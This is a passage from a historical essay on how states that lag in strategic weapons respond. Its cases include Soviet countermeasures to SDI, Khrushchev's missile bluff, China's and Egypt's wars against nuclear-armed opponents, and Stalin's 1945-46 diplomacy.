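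In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large packages of research. The D-20 package covered ground-based defences, including new systems for Moscow, and SK-1000 covered anti-satellite weapons and defences in space. The government wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case it needed a full defence, but it did not commit to deploying any of the systems. Many of the projects were older ones that had been relabelled, and SK-1000 included virtually every Soviet space launcher and satellite then in development.

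The Skif space laser shows how the Soviet effort to match SDI failed. Work on this anti-satellite weapon began in 1976, but by 1984 engineers still had no suitable laser. The 1985 decisions nevertheless required an early launch, even if only of a mock-up. By the time the spacecraft was ready, Gorbachev was negotiating over space weapons, and testing one would have been embarrassing. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The spacecraft was launched in May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Podvig thinks this failure probably spared Moscow a diplomatic setback.

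In October 1986, two days after Gorbachev and Reagan failed to agree at the Reykjavik summit, the Soviet leadership asked for proposals to speed up work on countermeasures. The resulting plans, approved in 1987, relied mostly on proven technology. New engines would shorten the time a rising missile was an easy target. Missiles would carry decoys and manoeuvring warheads, and would rotate in flight so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. In one design, a large missile would release eight second stages, giving the defence many targets early in the flight. Other projects were intended to attack the American satellites.

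Very little of this entered service, as the main projects in Podvig's account show.

| Project | Purpose | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Skif | Anti-satellite laser in orbit | Mock-up lost in May 1987; work stopped by September |
| Protivodeystviye | Decoys, faster-burning engines and other changes to missiles | Contingency plans; none of the countermeasures put into effect |
| IS-MU | Anti-satellite weapon launched from the ground | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
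| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite interceptors on missiles in silos | One suborbital test, in November 1990 |
| Albatros | Missile with a gliding warhead | Missile cancelled in 1989; glider tested twice in 1990 |

The Soviet Union planned to use the countermeasures if arms talks failed or the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. They could not be deployed until the next generation of Soviet missiles arrived, in about the mid-1990s. The delay was tolerable because the Americans were not close to deploying a defence. If SDI had moved faster, Moscow would have had only older missiles and no countermeasures during those years. Podvig argues that having a workable plan was enough to let the leadership go ahead with cuts in offensive weapons.

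Podvig rejects the popular view that SDI helped end the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a race it could not afford. He finds no evidence that the programme or the response to it added substantially to Soviet military spending. The most expensive projects predated SDI, and most of the others never got beyond paper research. He also thinks that SDI complicated the arms talks. Kataev's papers are good evidence of what the government planned and funded but weaker evidence of what Gorbachev privately feared, so SDI may have worried him more than the budgets suggest.

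### Russia's new weapons and Golden Dome

The Albatros glider survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. Russia tested it again in February 2004, less than two years after the United States left the ABM Treaty, and presented it as part of the response to American missile defence. In March 2018 President Putin unveiled Avangard, a glide vehicle that analysts commonly trace to Albatros, along with the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik and the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon. He said Russia had developed them in response to the American withdrawal from the treaty. Avangard entered service in December 2019.

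At the time, the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles, and Russia had about 1,500 deployed strategic warheads, so Russia could have overwhelmed that defence with ordinary missiles. The new weapons make more sense as insurance against a much larger future American system, though prestige and the interests of the design bureaus probably also contributed to their development, as they had in the 1980s.

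President Trump ordered work on such a system in January 2025. The plan, soon renamed Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit that would attack missiles shortly after launch. In May 2025 he put the cost at $175 billion and said the system would be working in about three years. That month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years.

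Russia and China replied in a joint statement on 8 May 2025, calling Golden Dome deeply destabilising and objecting to weapons in space. The plan gave both governments another argument for weapons they already wanted. In October 2025 Russia announced a long flight by Burevestnik, a low-flying cruise missile, and a test of Poseidon, a torpedo. Defences against ballistic missiles cannot reach the torpedo and would struggle to hit the cruise missile. But Russia had been developing both for years, so neither test shows that Golden Dome changed Russian plans. The same is true of China's hundreds of new missile silos and its 2021 test of a glide vehicle that travelled around much of the globe before gliding.

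These weapons have to be ready before the defence is, so the trailing state has a reason to start early. If the leading state then scales back its defence, as the United States did with SDI, the weapons may remain. Podvig thinks the anti-satellite weapons and advanced missiles the Soviet Union could have deployed would have made the nuclear balance less stable even if SDI had never worked.

### Khrushchev's missiles

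A bluff takes almost no resources and can begin at once. Soviet leaders had reason to think that bluffing worked. In 1955, a display at Moscow's Aviation Day helped persuade American analysts that the Soviet Union was building a huge bomber force. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes this episode as the "bomber gap". During the Suez crisis of November 1956, Khrushchev threatened Britain and France with missile attacks if they did not leave Egypt, though according to Holloway he could not have carried out the threat. Britain stopped its operation the next day. Most historians give far more credit to American opposition and financial pressure, but Khrushchev apparently believed that his threat had succeeded.

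Khrushchev's later claims had some basis in fact. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), ahead of the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. But it did not have a large force of missiles ready to fire. In February 1959 Khrushchev nevertheless announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", as quoted in the CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975). He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether the Americans believed in Soviet power.

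The first Soviet ICBM went on duty in January 1960, and only two had been deployed by the end of that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The American Atlas missile had been operational since September 1959. The United States was never behind in deployed ICBMs during the "missile gap", but its intelligence agencies forecast that it soon would be.

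| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 missiles by 1960 |
| Late 1957 | US Air Force | 500 missiles in 1960 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 36 missiles by the end of 1960, 100 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate by US intelligence agencies | 10–25 launchers |
| September 1961 | US Air Force, dissenting | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |

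Soviet secrecy made the claims hard to check. Foreigners could not travel in most of the country, and the CIA had few well-placed agents there. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane showed no sign of a rapidly growing missile force, so Eisenhower was sceptical of the alarm. But the flights had covered only part of the country, and he could not publish the photographs without admitting to the flights. The first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, definitive proof came only with another satellite mission in late 1961.

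By September 1961 most American analysts had concluded that the Soviet Union did not have a substantial ICBM force. Their estimate, which the State Department's Office of the Historian published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), rested on good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The Air Force still disagreed, partly because it took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy, including Khrushchev's threats, as evidence of a substantial missile force that did not exist.

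According to the same estimate, the first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in about 1958 the leadership had probably decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller one. The Soviet Union also had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. The analysts expected the new ICBM in the second half of 1962. The bluff might have hidden the shortage of ICBMs until then, but satellites exposed it about a year earlier.

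By that time the United States had reacted to the Soviet force it feared. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, recounts that the country started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after the Soviet launches of 1957. Khrushchev's boasts were only part of the reason. Sputnik and the missile tests were real achievements, the Air Force gained from high estimates of the threat, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. But the boasts worked against any Soviet interest in a smaller American build-up. By 1962 the United States had 203 ICBMs and 144 submarine-launched missiles, while the Soviet Union had 36 ICBMs and 72 submarine-launched missiles.

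The bluff also failed to win what Khrushchev wanted in Berlin. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a change in the city's status, and in June 1961 he set another six-month deadline, but he let both pass. In the autumn of 1961 American officials began saying publicly that their forces were far stronger. This exposed the bluff while the Soviet Union was still behind, and in 1962 he tried to improve the balance by sending missiles to Cuba. When his colleagues removed him in October 1964, one of them drew up an indictment to use if he refused to go. It accused him of having "wanted to frighten the Americans; however, they did not take fright" over Berlin, and said that the Soviet Union had been forced to retreat.

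## Conventional forces as a counterweight, and limited war against a nuclear state

Khrushchev had far fewer long-range missiles than he claimed, but the Soviet army in Germany had threatened Western Europe since before the Soviet Union had any such missiles. An army is a conventional counterweight if it is placed where it can take or threaten something the leading state values. The leading state then has to expect a large loss even if its decisive weapon works as planned.

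In the late 1940s American planners expected the Red Army to hold continental Europe while the slow US atomic campaign went on. The United States would then have had to choose between letting factories in France, Belgium and the Ruhr supply the Soviet war effort and bombing the people it was fighting to free. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the policy paper NSC 20/4 warned that Soviet control of these regions would create an unacceptable "concentration of hostile power". The United States had just fought a world war largely to prevent such a concentration.

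Such a hostage can protect a trailing state by making preventive war more destructive. In the earlier example, where the leading state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5 as its rival catches up, the leader gains by attacking only if the war would destroy less than 60 per cent of the prize. A war that began with the loss of Western Europe and ended with its reconquest might well destroy more than that. The army therefore gave the Soviet Union some protection while the country was still building its own bomb.

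The Soviet army made an American attack less attractive, but it also made the United States and its allies more dependent on nuclear weapons. In *Laying the Foundations*, a study of NATO in the 1950s, Kugler (1990) estimates that Western forces in Central Europe amounted to 9 full divisions in 1948 and about 17 in 1959. NATO's commanders thought they needed 50 to 60 for a solid conventional defence, or 30 if they could use nuclear weapons. In 1957 the alliance adopted a strategy that called for using nuclear weapons early in a war, partly because they were cheaper than divisions. This dependence made it more likely that any war in Europe would become nuclear.

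### How strong was the Soviet army?

Western governments usually credited the Soviet Union with about 175 divisions, and thought it could field 320 within thirty days of mobilisation. Comparing the 175 with the ten or so Western divisions of 1949 is misleading, because it sets the whole Soviet army against only the Western troops on the spot. If we count only the 30 to 35 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe, and value each at half an American division, the Soviet advantage before reinforcements arrived falls to between 1.5 and 1.75 to one.

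In *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* (1982), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that the West had greatly overestimated the threat. Only about a third of the 175 divisions were at full strength. Another third were partly manned, and the rest had only a small core of soldiers, to be filled out by reservists. Half of the army's transport was still horse-drawn in 1950. Many soldiers were doing reconstruction work or policing occupied countries. The Soviet Union had also torn up railway track in eastern Germany as reparations, and an offensive would have needed that track. Evangelista concluded that the Red Army could not have carried out the quick conquest that Western leaders feared.

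Phillip Karber and Jerald Combs defended the Western estimates in 1998. They pointed out that the 175 divisions had kept much of the equipment of a wartime army of about 500 divisions, so each was better armed than before. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* adds that understrength divisions could have filled their ranks quickly, perhaps in as little as five days. Victor Gobarev, who worked in Russian archives, found that the Soviet forces in Germany were considerably stronger than the Western forces facing them, but were not ready to attack at short notice because nobody had given them that task.

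Evangelista's evidence counts heavily against the most alarming forecasts. Kugler writes that Soviet forces in 1949 would almost certainly have reached the English Channel within a few days, but in 1940 the German army needed ten days from its own border, over a shorter distance. A slower Soviet advance would still have served as a counterweight, because the atomic campaign would have taken months and American leaders had to act on the forecasts they had.

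The bomb was probably not Stalin's main reason for keeping this army. According to figures Khrushchev published in 1960, post-war demobilisation had reduced the Soviet armed forces to 2.9 million people by 1948, and they grew to 5.8 million by 1955. They were smallest during the American nuclear monopoly, when a substitute for nuclear weapons would have been most needed, and most of their growth came after the first Soviet nuclear test, during the Korean War and NATO's build-up. Soviet troops were in Germany because they had defeated Hitler, and they stayed partly to keep Communist governments in power. They would probably have been there without the bomb, though it may have given Stalin another reason not to withdraw them.

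### Why a weak state may dare to fight

The Soviet Union never used its army against the West, and it ended the Berlin blockade rather than escalate. China and Egypt, which were much weaker, did attack the forces of nuclear powers. Avey thinks this is the usual pattern and that the conventional balance explains it.

A nuclear state can use its weapons to punish, by destroying cities until the enemy gives in, or to deny, by destroying the forces the enemy needs to win. Either way, its gain depends on how well it could do without them. As an invented example, suppose a nuclear state values victory at 100. Against a weak opponent, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning with conventional forces and a 95 per cent chance with nuclear ones, so a nuclear strike is worth 5. Against a strong opponent, the chances are 40 and 80 per cent, so the strike is worth 40. If the state values the harm from angry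 allies, ruined territory and other consequences at 20, it will use nuclear weapons only against the strong opponent.

Avey therefore predicts that most wars under a nuclear monopoly will be between a nuclear state and a much weaker one, and that they will not seriously endanger the nuclear state's territory, government or most important forces. He also expects the non-nuclear state's leaders to discuss what their opponent would gain and lose from a nuclear strike, and then to fight in a way that keeps the gains low. Alexander Lanoszka, in the roundtable that Mehta introduces, calls this a "Goldilocks rule", because the non-nuclear state must be strong enough to fight but not so strong that it frightens its opponent into considering nuclear weapons.

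Besides limiting its aims, the non-nuclear state can disperse its forces, threaten to use chemical weapons, or find a protector. Some of these measures may backfire. In *Roundtable 13-5* (Rubin, Gibbons and colleagues, 2021), another discussion of Avey's book, Jeffrey Kaplow notes that burying a target to protect it may leave nuclear weapons as the only way to destroy it. But nuclear weapons can be inefficient against troops. When the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked about nuclear options against Iraq in 1990, he reportedly learned that seriously damaging one Iraqi unit would take seventeen tactical weapons.

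The list of wars that Avey uses includes sixteen between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between states without nuclear weapons. There were also hundreds of smaller military disputes under a nuclear monopoly, where only one of the two states had nuclear weapons. The two war totals are similar even though far fewer pairs of states include exactly one nuclear power. Nine members of the United Nations now have nuclear weapons and 184 do not, which makes 1,656 pairs with a monopoly and 16,836 pairs with no nuclear weapons on either side. If those numbers had held throughout the period, wars would have been more than eight times as common per pair under a monopoly. There were fewer states and fewer nuclear powers for most of the period, but pairs with a monopoly would still be far outnumbered.

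The sixteen wars do not show that nuclear weapons attract attackers. Most nuclear powers are large states with interests and forces far from home, and they would probably have fought more than their share of wars without nuclear weapons. Kelly Greenhill, another contributor to Rubin and colleagues' roundtable, counts two-thirds of the sixteen as wars that the nuclear state started. The total is therefore weaker evidence of trailing states' boldness than it first seems.

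The data also only weakly support the prediction about strong and weak states. As Kaplow points out, most states strong enough to threaten the United States or the Soviet Union with conventional forces have nuclear weapons themselves, so there are few strong non-nuclear opponents that could have fought and chose not to. Israel is the main exception, because it has faced neighbours of roughly its own size, and the numbers for Israel do not fit the theory. Avey reasonably answers that these numbers leave out the superior quality of Israel's forces, but the evidence for the theory must then come mainly from the case studies.

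### Stalin's consent to the Korean War

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test. Kim Il Sung needed Soviet weapons and permission from Stalin, who had long refused it. Holloway doubts that the new bomb changed Stalin's mind, but some evidence suggests that it helped. In *Should We Fear This?* (2002), the historian Kathryn Weathersby quotes a Soviet summary of Stalin's talks with Kim in Moscow in April 1950. According to the summary, Stalin said that the mood in the United States was against intervening and that the Soviet bomb reinforced this mood. He also cited the new Soviet alliance with Communist China.

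So the bomb seems to have been one of several reasons Stalin expected the Americans to stay out, but it did not make him willing to fight them. He told Kim that the Soviet Union would not take part directly, and he made the invasion depend on Mao's approval. When the North Koreans raised the plan with Mao on 13 May, he first asked Moscow to confirm that Stalin had agreed, according to Avey's chapter *China versus the United States*. Mao feared that the invasion would provoke the United States, but he gave way to his new ally.

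Stalin's forecast was wrong. Truman decided within days to defend South Korea, and by October American troops had routed the North Korean army. Stalin then urged China to do the fighting. He used the reasoning of a state that expects to weaken: a war now would be better than one in several years, when Japan and South Korea would be stronger.

### China against the United States in Korea

China was in a poor position to fight the United States. Its air force was a year old, and American output per person was at least ten times China's. Marshal Lin Biao estimated that an American division had ten to twenty times the firepower of a Chinese one. But Mao feared that American troops would settle permanently on the Yalu River, next to China's main industrial region. In July, Zhou Enlai, the premier, had told the Soviet ambassador that China would intervene if the Americans crossed the 38th parallel,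 the pre-war border between North and South Korea. American troops crossed it on 7 October.

Chinese leaders discussed the atomic bomb before they decided to intervene in Korea. In August 1950 some generals argued that the Americans could not use it on a battlefield without hitting their own side, and that world opinion would make them hesitate. Lin Biao opposed intervention at a meeting on 6 October, warning that the United States might attack China with atomic bombs. To win over reluctant colleagues, Mao said that China would answer atomic bombs with hand grenades.

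The negotiations over Soviet air support give some idea of how worried Mao was. On 5 October the Chinese leadership agreed to send troops if the Soviet Union helped. Zhou went to see Stalin, and on 11 October the two reported that Soviet air support would not be ready and that Chinese troops should not cross the border. Mao halted the operation the next day. On 13 October he persuaded his colleagues to go ahead anyway, arguing that Soviet aircraft would at least defend China itself. Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu on 19 October.

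*China versus the United States* argues that if Mao had wanted Soviet aircraft only to help his soldiers in Korea, he would have had little reason to go ahead on a promise that covered only Chinese territory. His decision makes more sense if he feared an atomic attack on Chinese cities, because the aircraft could intercept bombers and their presence might make Washington fear a wider war with Moscow. But Mao wrote to Zhou of "comprehensive bombing", which did not require atomic weapons. American bombers had burned much of Tokyo without them in one night in 1945. The episode therefore shows that Mao feared for China's cities, but it is weaker evidence that he feared the atomic bomb in particular.

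China held back in several ways. It called its soldiers "volunteers" and did not declare war. In the first campaign, which began on 25 October, Chinese commanders concentrated on South Korean units and hoped the Americans would stop when they met Chinese troops. The Americans kept advancing. On 25 November the Chinese attacked them in force and drove them back down the peninsula. Even then China did not attack American forces outside Korea, and it later refused to let its aircraft strike south of the 38th parallel, while American forces stayed south of the Yalu.

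China confined the war to Korea but did not limit the violence there. Mao had the ambitious aim of killing enough American soldiers to make the United States leave Korea. The geographic limits were believable mainly because China had no means of attacking Japan or the American mainland. Reid Pauly, in the roundtable with Mehta, observes that states with limited means can more easily convince others that their aims are limited too.

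Chinese leaders kept preparing for a nuclear attack throughout the war. They moved machinery inland from the coast in late 1950, sent nuclear specialists to the front in 1952 and built atomic shelters in the Korean mountains in 1953. They had reason to be careful. Greenhill notes that Truman avoided using nuclear weapons, but that the Eisenhower administration had a plan to use them if the 1953 peace talks failed. Zhou thought America's allies would not accept this, for fear of a world war. His view was never tested, because the war ended that July, after Stalin's death brought in a Soviet leadership that wanted peace.

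### The Taiwan Strait

After their defeat in the Chinese Civil War, the Nationalists held Taiwan and some small islands just off the mainland. Jinmen, one of the largest, is less than two miles from the Chinese coast and about 140 miles from Taiwan. China began shelling it on 3 September 1954, hoping to discourage the United States from signing a defence treaty with the Nationalists. The United States signed one in December anyway. On 18 January 1955 Chinese forces took another island, Yijiangshan, partly to find out how much territory the treaty covered.

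China was far more careful with American forces than it had been in Korea. According to *China versus the United States*, Mao ordered his troops never to fire on Americans first, and he delayed one assault because the US Navy was exercising nearby. Chinese pilots were not allowed to attack American aircraft that entered Chinese airspace unless the Americans attacked first. Mao also let American ships evacuate Nationalist soldiers from the Dachen islands.

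In early 1955 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, talked more openly about using nuclear weapons. In April, Zhou offered to negotiate. The timing suggests the threats may have helped, but China had already been avoiding American forces for months before they were made. The historian Shu Guang Zhang goes further and argues that China would have tried to take Jinmen and the other offshore islands if it had not feared a nuclear attack.

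On 23 August 1958 China began shelling Jinmen again. The shelling lasted two months and killed or wounded nearly 2,500 Nationalists. Zhou told the Soviet foreign minister that China was ready to endure atomic bombs and the destruction of its cities. Mao's orders were much more cautious. When American warships began escorting Nationalist supply ships, he told Ye Fei, his commander on the coast, to fire only at the Nationalist ships. Ye was not to fire back at the Americans without an order, and he asked three times whether he had understood correctly.

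Wu Lengxi, a newspaper editor close to the leadership, recalled Mao saying that October that China had only "hand grenades", which were good enough for fighting the Nationalists on the islands but not for fighting Americans who had nuclear weapons. Although it is a recollection, this is the most direct evidence from the three Chinese cases that the bomb affected a particular decision. It also qualifies Mao's public description of the atomic bomb as a "paper tiger". He believed that the United States would lose in the long run, but he took care not to give it a reason to use the bomb in the meantime.

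Mao had other reasons to stop. His navy could not have beaten the American fleet, and he had begun to think that taking the islands would be a mistake. Dulles hinted in September that the Nationalists might withdraw from them, and Mao and Zhou suspected a plan to separate Taiwan from China permanently. They preferred to leave the islands in Nationalist hands and shell them whenever they wanted to raise tension. From 25 October China shelled Jinmen only on odd-numbered days. Fear of the bomb, naval weakness and the politics of Taiwan all gave Mao reason to hold back, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

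### Egypt in 1973

Israel captured the Sinai from Egypt in 1967. By 1973 Egyptian leaders knew that Israel had nuclear weapons. They thought Israel would use them only if Egyptian troops crossed its pre-1967 border, about 200 kilometres from the Egyptian front line on the Suez Canal. On 6 October that year, as Syria attacked in the north, Egyptian troops crossed the canal, took a strip of land on the other side and stopped.

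Rebecca Davis Gibbons finds this evidence more convincing than the evidence for Iraq or the Berlin blockade, because the Egyptians had identified a particular threshold and planned to stay short of it. But the conventional balance explains Egypt's restraint equally well. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles covered only a narrow belt beyond the canal, and outside it Egyptian tanks would have been exposed to a much better Israeli air force. When Egypt did advance further on 14 October, to relieve the pressure on Syria, it lost about 250 tanks in a day. Even that attack was aimed at mountain passes more than 100 kilometres short of the Israeli border.

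Egypt also had to worry that Israel would misread its aims. Avey accepts that Israel could not have known at the start that these were limited. Moshe Dayan, the Israeli defence minister, reportedly spoke of the "end of the third temple", meaning the end of the Jewish state. Lanoszka questions whether Egypt's plan can have been as safe as the theory implies, since it depended on Israeli leaders seeing a surprise attack as limited. Egypt tried to explain its aims through its secret channel to Washington. But Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, later wrote that Egypt had shown its Syrian allies a more ambitious plan than it meant to carry out, because they would not have joined a war for so little.

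There is some evidence that Israel checked its nuclear weapons during the war, perhaps to alarm the United States into helping. Israel recovered with conventional forces, crossed the canal and trapped the Egyptian Third Army. The Soviet Union then proposed to intervene, and Avey thinks it probably would have intervened if Israel had used a nuclear weapon. Egypt lost on the battlefield but later regained the Sinai through a US-mediated settlement. Pauly thinks China arguably gained the most from challenging a nuclear power, while Egypt had mixed results and Iraq lost badly.

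Egypt and China both had Soviet help. Gibbons argues that if the Soviet promise of protection was credible, their conflicts were closer to disputes between two nuclear powers than to cases of nuclear monopoly. Avey treats a protector as one way a non-nuclear state can make a strike less attractive to its opponent. On either view, the two cases are weaker evidence of what a trailing state would dare to do alone.

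### The norm against nuclear use, and other objections

Avey doubts that a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that nuclear use is wrong, explains why trailing states fight nuclear-armed ones. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that this taboo has developed since 1945 and that nuclear threats against non-nuclear states are therefore no longer credible. Avey replies that leaders who believed this would not have needed to build shelters, look for a protector or limit their attacks. A taboo should also protect strong and weak states equally, so it cannot explain why strong ones would be more cautious. He does think the taboo has some influence, because leaders such as the Chinese generals of 1950 expected a nuclear strike to turn world opinion against the United States.

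Lanoszka objects that most of the cases come too early to test the taboo. It had hardly formed when the Soviet Union and China confronted the United States, and Israel had only recently acquired its weapons in 1973. In the remaining case, Iraq, Saddam Hussein said that the Americans or British would use atomic weapons against him if the fighting became difficult. Gibbons suspects that some of his talk of nuclear attack was boasting to impress other Arab leaders and his own public. Avey answers that Iraqi officials also discussed nuclear attack among themselves, and that these discussions affected their policies.

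If the taboo against using nuclear weapons has grown stronger, non-nuclear states should have become bolder over time. In his reply to the reviewers, Avey tested this with a standard dataset of wars and military disputes. After adjusting for the number of nuclear states, he found that conflicts in which only one side had nuclear weapons had become slightly less common. He calls the test very incomplete. It can't settle the question, partly because American conventional weapons have also become much more accurate, so a weak state could stop fearing nuclear attack and still have good reason to avoid war.

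Greenhill doubts that weak states choose war because they have found a safe way to fight. If they had, she argues, there should have been more than sixteen such wars. She thinks many felt they had no choice, because the nuclear state kept demanding more or because their leaders would have lost power if they did nothing. Avey largely agrees. In his cases the non-nuclear state usually thought its position was getting worse, as the bargaining account of war predicts. But he maintains that desperate leaders still took nuclear weapons into account when deciding how to fight.

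The reviewers also ask how a non-nuclear state can know where its opponent's nuclear threshold lies. The threshold may depend on who is in charge. Greenhill reports that before the 1967 war Israel may have had a plan to use a nuclear device, which Dayan reportedly favoured and the prime minister, Levi Eshkol, did not. Kaplow adds that a nuclear state may benefit from keeping its threshold vague, since an opponent unsure how far it can safely go may decide not to start. Avey accepts that the leaders of the non-nuclear states were gambling, and that some may have decided to fight and only then found reasons to dismiss the nuclear danger.

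No such gamble has yet ended in a nuclear strike. Avey infers that the leaders did not overestimate what their opponents would tolerate, and may have stopped well short of provoking nuclear use. But sixteen wars are too few to show that the risk was small. If each war had carried an independent 5 per cent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 44 per cent chance that none of them led to a strike.

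## Seeking territory, bases and political concessions as compensation

A trailing state that does not want to fight may try to offset the gap with territory, bases or political concessions. Land between it and its rival gives it more warning of an attack and makes the rival's bombers fly further. A base near the rival can put the rival within range of weapons that cannot reach it from home. Political concessions, such as recognition of a friendly government next door, can secure gains that the state might be too weak to defend later.

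In the bargaining model, compensation can prevent a war because it lasts. In the earlier example, a state attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.3. If the rival hands over land that keeps that future chance above about 0.42, waiting becomes better than attacking. The state doesn't have to rely on a promise, because it holds the land. The rival has reason to make this trade only if it fears an attack. A trailing state that is too weak to attack has little to offer in exchange, so it will often have to take compensation for itself or get none.

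A rival's new weapon can also make the trailing state more stubborn in negotiations. It may refuse terms it would have accepted before the weapon existed, because the leading state might take a concession as a sign of fear and ask for more.

### The London meeting of September 1945

On 11 September 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima, the foreign ministers of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China met in London to prepare peace treaties with Italy and Germany's other wartime allies. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, expected the atomic bomb to make the Soviets more amenable. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Byrnes wanted "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket" at the meeting, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

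Stalin directed his foreign minister, Molotov, by telegram, often more than once a day, and Pechatnov (1999) reconstructs the meeting from these telegrams in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*. On 12 September Stalin told Molotov to concede nothing over Romania, whose pro-Soviet government the Americans and British would not recognise. If they kept refusing, Molotov was to hold up the Italian treaty, which mattered most to them. Stalin added the next day that if the Western powers then signed with Italy without the Soviet Union, it would have a precedent for making its own treaties in Eastern Europe.

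Molotov at first looked for a deal and liked Byrnes's proposal for a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years. Stalin rejected it, partly because it would give the United States an equal role in European affairs. He also reprimanded Molotov for letting France and China join the discussion of treaties that did not concern them under that summer's Potsdam agreement, since their presence allowed the Americans to talk of majorities and minorities. On 22 September Molotov demanded that the ministers reverse the arrangement, and work on the treaties stopped.

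The Soviet Union also wanted an Allied council to govern Japan, where the American general Douglas MacArthur had sole charge. When the Americans and British would not discuss it, Stalin called their refusal "the pinnacle of arrogance" (*Stalin telegram to Molotov*, 1945). The next day he told Molotov to yield nothing, even if the meeting failed. Molotov agreed that failure was better than significant concessions, but he still wanted to settle if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan (*Molotov telegram to Stalin*, 1945). They gave way on neither, and the meeting ended in early October without even a communiqué.

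There is some evidence that the bomb contributed to this stubbornness. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, Molotov took a hard line in London to show that nuclear weapons would not intimidate his country. The chapter also quotes Stalin as saying that the Soviet Union had given "no grounds for thinking that anything could intimidate us". Pechatnov thinks Stalin saw toughness as the best way to reduce the value of the American "atomic ace".

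But none of the telegrams that Pechatnov quotes from the London meeting mentions the bomb. The reasons they give for standing firm are that Stalin wanted to keep friendly governments in Romania and Bulgaria, avoid being outnumbered, and have a say in Japan. He came closest to mentioning the bomb in a telegram of 9 December, where he wrote that the Soviet Union would get nothing serious from such partners if it began "to give in to intimidation". He may have had the bomb in mind, but much of the telegram is about elections in the Balkans and Molotov's lenience towards foreign journalists.

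The American position had changed too. Gill's *Cold War Origins* reviews the work of the historian Gar Alperovitz, who argued that the bomb made American diplomacy firmer. On this account, the Soviet Union was briefly more willing to yield after Hiroshima, and talks broke down only when the Americans kept trying to influence the governments of Romania and Bulgaria, which were already well within the Soviet sphere. The London deadlock could therefore have arisen because the American government had become bolder, while the Soviet government still wanted roughly what it had wanted in the spring.

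Stalin's refusal to yield worked fairly well at first. Byrnes proposed another meeting, in Moscow in December, without France and China. The ministers agreed to an Allied council for Japan and to small changes in the Romanian and Bulgarian governments, which opened the way to Western recognition. In return, the Soviet Union accepted a wider peace conference and a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Stalin took the invitation to Moscow as proof that "tenacity" worked. But Truman thought Byrnes had conceded too much, and the Americans soon backed away from some of the agreements, beginning with the one on Japan.

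Moscow also had little need to hurry. Time magazine described two Western "melting assets": the atomic secret, which the United States could not keep indefinitely, and the large Western armies, which were going home.

### Hokkaido, Iran and the Turkish Straits

In mid-August 1945 Stalin asked Truman to change the order specifying which Allied forces would accept Japanese surrenders in each area. His *Draft Message from Joseph Stalin to Harry S. Truman* (1945) asked for all of the Kurile Islands, which the Allies had promised him at Yalta in February, and for the northern half of Hokkaido, which they had not. Truman agreed to the Kuriles but refused Hokkaido, and he asked for American air base rights on one of the Kuriles (*Translation of Message from Harry S. Truman to Joseph Stalin*, 1945). Stalin replied, in a message Molotov cabled to the Soviet ambassador, that he and his colleagues had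 not expected such an answer.

Stalin had meant the request seriously. Documents in the University of Maryland's digital archive include an operational plan for invading Hokkaido and orders for air support. The landing was due on 24 August, but Stalin cancelled it on 22 August. On 27 August the Soviet military forbade its forces to send any ship or aircraft towards the island.

The bomb may have had more to do with this retreat than with the original demand. In a Wilson Center article, the historian Sergey Radchenko considers whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki intimidated Stalin into cancelling the landing. But in a passage quoted on the website beststory.ca, he gives a different explanation. Hokkaido was not part of the Yalta deal, so seizing it would have put at risk the gains that were, including the Kuriles and southern Sakhalin. At that point Stalin still wanted American recognition of his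 sphere of interest more than extra territory.

Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran during the war and were due to leave by 2 March 1946. They stayed past the deadline. Iran took the matter to the United Nations with American support, and the troops were gone by May. When Iran later reneged on an oil agreement, Stalin did not send them back.

The Soviet Union also wanted control of the Turkish Straits, the only way out of the Black Sea for its ships. On 7 August 1946 it formally asked to revise the treaty that governed the Straits, and it moved modest forces in the region. Turkey refused with American and British support, and after a brief exchange Moscow dropped the matter.

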